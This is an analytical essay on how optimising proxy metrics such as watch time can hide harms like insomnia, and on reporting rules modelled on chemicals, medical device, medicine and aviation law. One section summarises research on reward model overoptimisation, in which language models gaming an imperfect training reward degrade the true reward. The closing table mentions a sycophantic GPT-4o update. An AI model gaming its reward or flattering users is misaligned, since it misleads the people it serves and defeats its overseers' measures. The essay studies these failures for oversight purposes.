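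Self-reported surveys contain errors because people forget, exaggerate and misunderstand questions. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called them "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). In a randomised comparison, however, much of the error should be the same in both groups and cancel out. Survey error therefore weakens a claim that 10.4% of users have insomnia much more than a claim that the new ranking raised the rate by 0.4 points.

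### Curves from the laboratory

Experimenters can measure proxy and outcome much more often in a laboratory than on a platform. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study of how language models respond to an imperfect training score. The score comes from a reward model trained to imitate people's ratings, so it is a proxy for the ratings people would give.

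Gao and colleagues used a second, fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so they could check the true reward as often as they liked. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward rose and then declined as training moved the language model further from its starting point. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the true reward falls as the proxy score rises.

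The curve has a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). R falls back to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. The proxy score alone does not show where either point lies.

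*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later found the same shape in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well when GPT-4's judgements were used as the true reward. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

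These experiments show that optimising a proxy can help at first and do damage later, though the "true" reward was itself another model's judgement. The formula may not apply to a video feed. If something similar happens there, a holdout that finds no harm from one ranking change is only weak evidence that the next will be harmless, and the company would have to repeat the comparison as it keeps optimising.

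### Obstacles inside a company

The obstacles are partly organisational. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) after holding three workshops with practitioners and reviewing the literature. A summary by the consultancy iason lists problems including misaligned incentives, costs, shortages of expertise, privacy, and the difficulty of collecting reliable "ground truth" (data on what actually happened) and defining useful metrics for effects on society.

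For the video company, the ground truth would be users' answers about their sleep. Those answers are health data, and many people would not want them linked to their viewing history.

Long holdouts also bring technical problems. Engineers have to keep an old version working, and they usually keep changing the new one. If they change the ranking every week, a six-month holdout measures the combined effect of 26 changes. If the holdout showed harm to sleep, the company wouldn't know which change to reverse, although it could then test the most likely causes separately.

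### When the comparison gives the wrong answer

A holdout works only if the new ranking doesn't affect the people in it. Suppose video makers respond to the new ranking with more cliffhangers, and these videos also reach people on the old ranking. If insomnia in the holdout rises to 10.2%, the comparison shows an effect of 0.2 points instead of 0.4. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 360,000 answers per group, which a 1% holdout could provide only if 72% of the people in it responded.

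Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since randomising users cannot capture how advertisers and publishers react. Milli and colleagues similarly note that an engagement ranking affects what people post and whom they follow, and so changes the chronological feed they used for comparison. The company could reduce such spillovers by launching the ranking in randomly chosen regions, but it would have few regions to compare, and users' sleep would differ between regions for many other reasons.

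Attrition, the loss of people from a study, can be even more damaging. Suppose 5% of the new ranking's users who have insomnia delete the app and never see the survey, while nobody else leaves. The measured insomnia rate among the new ranking's users falls from 10.4% to 9.9%. The ranking would then appear to have slightly improved sleep, partly because it had driven away some of the people it harmed.

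This is a realistic concern, because Meta found that teenagers who said Instagram interfered with their lives were more likely to delete it. The remedy is to survey everyone originally assigned to each group, including those who have left, by email if necessary. Short experiments have a related bias, because they are more likely to include daily users of an app than occasional ones.

The timing of measurement also matters. In the Pandora study, some effects of advertising were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A company that surveyed users after two weeks could find no effect and take that as evidence against a harm that takes six months to develop.

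A survey of users also misses harm to non-users. If late-night videos keep users' partners awake, neither group's answers will include the partners' lost sleep. Measuring that harm would require surveying whole households or regions and randomising the ranking at the same level.

### When the outcome becomes a target

A company that finds a good outcome measure will want to optimise for it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) encourages platforms to optimise for what people want on reflection, using surveys, explicit preferences and signals that take deliberate effort. This could well produce a better ranking than one based on watch time, but once engineers train the ranking to improve survey answers, those answers become a proxy, and the company needs another outcome measure to check them against.

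The workshop participants gave an example of how a good predictor can fail once people target it. Analysts might find that users who are active at seven days tend to still be active at 60 days. A team could then raise seven-day activity by sending a notification every seventh day, but that activity would no longer predict whether users stay.

Similarly, if bonuses depended on the insomnia survey, a team might send it on Sunday mornings, when people have slept longer, or recommend soothing videos just before it. If the company tested many versions and chose the one with the best survey score, that version may also have scored well partly by luck, so the company would have to retest it with new users.

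Béjar's team proposed that Instagram set formal goals for reducing the bad experiences users described. Béjar says the company did not adopt all of the team's recommendations on measurement, reporting and goals. Goals could have given safety work more influence over launches, and without them Instagram could more easily ignore the survey results. The risk of gaming is therefore better handled by protecting the measure than by avoiding goals. For example, people outside the product teams could run a second survey with different questions.

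## Reporting criteria that would capture these failures

A company that ran a careful survey and found a divergence would still have no duty to tell anyone, because AI reporting laws mostly require reports only after an event. Some older reporting systems do not require an event first. US chemical companies must report what they learn about a risk, makers of medical devices in the EU must report an unusual rise in minor problems, drug companies must report on a timetable, and pilots can report in confidence.

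### What a company knows: US chemicals law

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain "information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk. They are exempt if they know that the agency already has the information. In its guidance, EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. Before the law, manufacturers did not always report such information promptly. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of evidence that vinyl chloride caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

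The threshold is lower than "substantial" suggests. According to EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, it depends on how serious and how likely the effect is, without regard to the chemical's benefits. Preliminary results can be reportable. For the gravest effects, such as cancer and birth defects, a company does not have to consider whether anyone has been exposed, because the fact that the chemical is on sale is enough evidence of exposure.

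If a similar law covered the video app, the analyst's holdout result could be reportable as soon as she had it. She would not need a date for the harm, an identified victim or a relative risk above 2.

EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. It now expects about 552 submissions a year from 35 companies. Each submission takes about 50 hours and costs about $5,000 to prepare, not counting the research behind it. Most reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford to test chemicals for toxicity.

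These totals cannot show how many findings companies kept to themselves. DuPont withheld for almost 20 years blood data it obtained in 1981 from pregnant workers and their babies. The data showed that PFOA, a chemical it used in connection with Teflon products, passed from mother to fetus. EPA learned of this in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents while suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water.

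In a memo on the case, EPA (2013) put the theoretical maximum penalty for that one omission at $183.8 million. But a judge might have reduced it to $16.6 million by counting only the five years before EPA's complaint, or to $6.1 million by deciding that the omission had not directly disrupted EPA's work. DuPont was also prepared to argue that the data only confirmed what it had already reported from animals.

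The 2005 settlement covered eight alleged violations and included a $10.25 million penalty, which EPA called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million in total and did not admit liability.

### A rise in minor problems: EU medical devices

Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires medical device manufacturers to report "any statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects. This applies only if the increase could significantly change the balance between the device's benefits and risks and make those risks unacceptable.

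Suppose 10,000 people wear a glucose sensor, and its maker expects 20 reports of skin irritation a year but receives 35. No single case would be a serious incident, but chance alone would produce 35 or more reports in fewer than one year in 500. If the rise also changed the sensor's benefit–risk balance enough, the maker would have to report it.

The manufacturer sets the expected frequency, the statistical method and the observation period in its own documents, as the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024) explains. Setting these in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, but if the manufacturer states a high expected frequency, the actual frequency can rise further before the increase counts.

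The main weakness of trend reporting for the video app is that it usually starts with problems somebody has noticed. Someone with a rash under a sensor can guess the cause and complain, but users of the app would not connect their insomnia to it.

Compliance is hard to judge because there appears to be no public count of trend reports. The duty has applied since May 2021, but the guidance was still a draft when *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) came out more than four years later. The UK has a similar duty, and MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* lists both serious incidents and adverse trends as things device makers must report.

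### Reports on a timetable: medicines

Companies that sell medicines in the EU must also send regulators periodic safety update reports. These are usually due every six months for a medicine's first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Each report combines the evidence on benefits and risks, including the results of all studies, and includes an estimate of how many people have taken the medicine. There is no harm threshold, so a company must report even if it thinks nothing has gone wrong.

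A timetable makes late or missing reports easy to detect because the regulator knows when each one is due, whereas it cannot know when a chemical company has a study it hasn't reported. Even a report submitted on time may lack a useful comparison. US law required periodic reports while rofecoxib was on sale, but the clearest evidence of its danger came from a trial with a placebo group.

Regular reports also cost money, and regulators sometimes decide that they are not worth it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (December 2025) would require fewer periodic safety reports on medical devices and allow 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*.

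### Reports in confidence: aviation

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report anything they think made flying less safe, whether or not it caused harm. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, generally may not use the reports to punish people unless they involve accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it.

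NASA has received well over a million reports. Since reporting is voluntary, nobody can calculate a compliance rate, but people evidently use the system.

This would be harder to make work for the video company's analyst. A promise from the regulator is valuable to a pilot because she fears losing her licence, but the analyst has no licence and fears her employer instead. Removing her name might not help either if only three people at the company had seen the sleep results.

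*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, medicines and pesticides. It concludes that one system rarely succeeds both at learning from failures and at holding companies responsible, because people will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. Policymakers who want both may need separate systems. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees.

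Wei and Heim's working definition of an incident still requires an event that caused or nearly caused harm. The criteria below are meant to work without such an event. They combine the older models and the holdout methods in the previous section. They are not a published proposal, and their numbers are illustrative.

### A confirmed divergence above a set size

A law based on the trend trigger could require a company to report when three conditions hold:

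- The proxy has improved.
- In two separate random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on an outcome chosen in advance lies wholly on the harmful side of zero.
- The best estimate is at least 10,000 extra cases of a serious condition, or one extra case per 100 people exposed.

The video app would easily meet the size condition. The interval of 0.13 to 0.67 percentage points is 65,000 to 335,000 people among 50 million users. The alternative of one case per 100 is for smaller systems, such as software that a single hospital uses.

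The second sample reduces false alarms. If a company runs 1,000 experiments on changes that do not affect sleep, and tests each at the 5% level, about 50 will show a statistically significant effect by chance, and about 25 of those will show harm. A regulator that received all 25 reports would soon stop reading them. If the company repeats those 25 experiments with new people, on average fewer than one will show significant harm again.

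Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 changes are harmful and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the harm. The first round would produce about eight true alarms and 25 false ones. The second would leave about six true alarms and, on average, 0.6 false ones, so about nine in ten reports would be right.

Requiring two surveys in a row to detect an effect would make the company miss more real harm. With 100,000 answers per group, one survey has an 84% chance of detecting the app's extra insomnia, but the chance that two in a row both detect it is only 71%. Raising that to 84% would take about 128,000 answers per group in each survey.

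The size condition would hardly reduce false alarms here because, with 100,000 answers per group, a result must already correspond to at least about 130,000 extra cases to be significant. The condition would matter more for rare diseases and for very large surveys that can detect trivial effects.

A company could avoid reporting by never running the second survey. The law would therefore need a time limit, such as six months, after which the company would have to report the first result as unconfirmed.

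### An internal study that finds harm from a core metric

A criterion closer to section 8(e) would require a company to report within 30 days of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that increasing one of its core metrics harms people. The criterion would cover interviews, leaked complaints from advertisers and analyses of old data, as well as experiments.

Managers may reply that the study found a trade-off, and that a company should not have to report every downside of a decision it considers right overall.

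Article 88 of the device law lets a manufacturer weigh the harm against the benefits before it reports, whereas section 8(e) of the chemicals law leaves the benefits out at that stage. The chemicals rule is the better model here, because a manager who weighs the benefits may sincerely find nothing to report. EPA screens each section 8(e) notice and does not necessarily act on it, so a company can report a risk and still argue that the product is worth it.

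That answer will not fully reassure a company's lawyers, because plaintiffs could use the report. Keeping the report secret would remove that danger but also most of its value to the public. EPA publishes the notices but lets companies claim confidentiality for business information. An AI regulator could similarly name the system and the metric and publish the estimated effect, without releasing the internal messages about them.

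Project Mercury, Meta's abandoned study of people who stopped using its platforms, shows where disputes would arise. A preliminary result can count under section 8(e) of the chemicals law, so stopping after the pilot would not in itself have removed the duty to report. But Meta could have argued that a result distorted by participants' expectations did not "reasonably support" any conclusion. The law also exempts information the regulator already has, so Meta could have said that outside researchers had already published similar findings. Mercury tested whole platforms, so a rule limited to core metrics might not have covered it.

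Under the chemicals law, contract laboratories and consultants do not have to report, although their clients do. If legislators had copied that law exactly, the survey firm Nielsen, which worked on the study, would have had no duty to report.

Penalties have to be large enough to matter, but large penalties can discourage companies from looking for problems they would have to report. EPA (1991) noted complaints from companies that "very high monetary penalties" deterred them from auditing past studies and reporting them. The agency responded with a one-time audit programme on more lenient terms, and 123 companies had settled by 1996.

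EPA's changing statements about the programme left doubt over what companies had to report in the meantime, and this unexpectedly weakened the agency's later case over the drinking water near DuPont's plant. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the agreements. An amnesty for old studies of engagement metrics could be worthwhile, but it would need to set out exactly what it covered and when it ended.

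### A scheduled report of proxy and outcome together

The strongest objection to requiring companies to report what they know is that it rewards ignorance. Section 8(e) of the US chemicals law partly addresses this. EPA says companies do not have to search for information, but the reporting duty covers what a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know, and deliberately avoiding information is no excuse. A regulator would still struggle to prove that a prudent video company would survey its users' sleep. The same law also lets EPA fill such gaps with rules that require testing.

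The equivalent for AI would be a yearly report that sets the proxy beside the outcome. It could apply to systems with more than 10 million users, and to smaller ones that affect people's healthcare, jobs or credit. For the video app, it might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity the system maximises | Watch time |
| People exposed | 49.5 million, with 500,000 in a holdout |
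| Effect on the proxy | 5% increase |
| Effect on insomnia | 0.4 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.67) |
| Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | 0.38 points |

The last line prevents a company from passing off a survey with too few answers as good news.

This is also the only one of the three criteria that would show stagnation, because the company would have to report both figures even if there were no harm to confirm and no worrying study to disclose.

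Choosing which outcomes to report would be difficult. Doctors use accepted questionnaires for insomnia and depression, but people disagree about what a healthy political debate looks like, let alone how to measure one. A regulator could start with a short list of outcomes that researchers already know how to measure, and let each company add others. Companies would report the numbers without having to declare that anyone had been harmed. The list would leave out some important harms, probably including the most political ones, but it would still be better than reporting only watch time.

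Part of the legal basis already exists. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not specify how to analyse the monitoring data. A regulator could therefore ask for this comparison in guidance, although making it compulsory might take new legislation.

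### A database record for an ongoing condition

Sidhu and colleagues list counting the harm that one model spreads across many people as an open problem. Mengesha and colleagues avoid part of it by starting with a question instead of an event: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity that exposes them to harm, R is the risk event and T is the timeframe. Analysts then estimate harm and exposure separately, so they do not mistake a more popular product for a more dangerous one.

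For the video app, the question might be how many adult users who get the new ranking have insomnia in a six-month period. Nobody has to identify a first victim to answer it. But the answer is about 5.2 million, and most of those people would have had insomnia anyway.

PICO, a set of headings that doctors use to frame a research question (patient, intervention, comparison and outcome), partly inspired the format. Mengesha and colleagues' version omits the comparison because their method compares one period with the next. That works for spotting a large trend, but for a proxy optimisation failure, the question should end with "compared with similar people on the old ranking", which changes the answer to 200,000.

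Their default settings would also miss this harm. Under these settings, a change counts as flat if the logarithm of the ratio between two periods is within 0.05 of zero, roughly a 5% change. The rise from 10% to 10.4% gives 0.039, so the trend would count as unclassifiable. Analysts can narrow that band, and would have good reason to with a large randomised survey.

A database could use the extended question as the title of a new type of record for ongoing conditions. Each record would hold:

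- the system, the change to it and the quantity it maximises
- the outcome and the comparison group
- the estimated number of extra cases, as a range
- the dates when the harm began, when somebody first found evidence and when the public learned of it
- every study, lawsuit and news report about the same question

Giving a range instead of a single count would also suit the existing data. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 entries they found on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them described large groups. They also recommend that analysts not estimate a harm when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A record marked "nobody has measured this" would at least stop researchers from treating an empty database as evidence of safety.

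### Testing the criteria on four cases

The table applies each criterion to the situation as it was before the harm became public. It also includes a confidential channel for employees and the new type of database record. The video app is in its original state, with no holdout or sleep survey.

| Criterion | Video app | Health-risk score | Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" | GPT-4o update |
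|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed divergence | No, because nobody measured sleep | No, because nobody compared scores with health | Possibly, on users' opinions of their feeds | No, because there was no time to confirm one |
| Internal study | No | Only after outside researchers raised the problem | Probably, by 2019 | No, because testers had only impressions |
| Scheduled report | Yes, if it had to cover sleep | Yes, if it had to cover health | Partly | Too late for the update itself |
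| Confidential report | No, because no employee knew | None likely | Probably | Possibly, from the uneasy testers |
| Ongoing-condition record | Only after someone published a study | From 2019 | From 2021 | Yes, linking the update to later evidence |

Of these criteria, only the scheduled report would reveal the video app's harm, by forcing the company to measure sleep. The same is largely true of the health-risk score. The hospital had the patients' records and Optum had the software, so the law would have to specify which of them should make the comparison. A report in 2014 would have come about five years before the first public evidence.

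The duty to report an internal study would probably have made the most difference in Facebook's case. The company's researchers were describing the problem by April 2019, more than two years before the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it. A scheduled report would have recorded what users thought of their feeds but might have left out political anger, because there was no agreed way to measure it.

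None of the three reporting criteria would have improved on the response to the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI explained it within a week. A yearly report might have done more about the slower harm from earlier sycophantic versions. Legislators should therefore add the criteria to event triggers rather than replace the triggers with them.

This test favours the criteria, because people who draft a rule with these cases in mind tend to write one that fits them. A fairer test would apply the same wording to cases the drafters had never seen, and count how many harmless product changes companies would also have to report.
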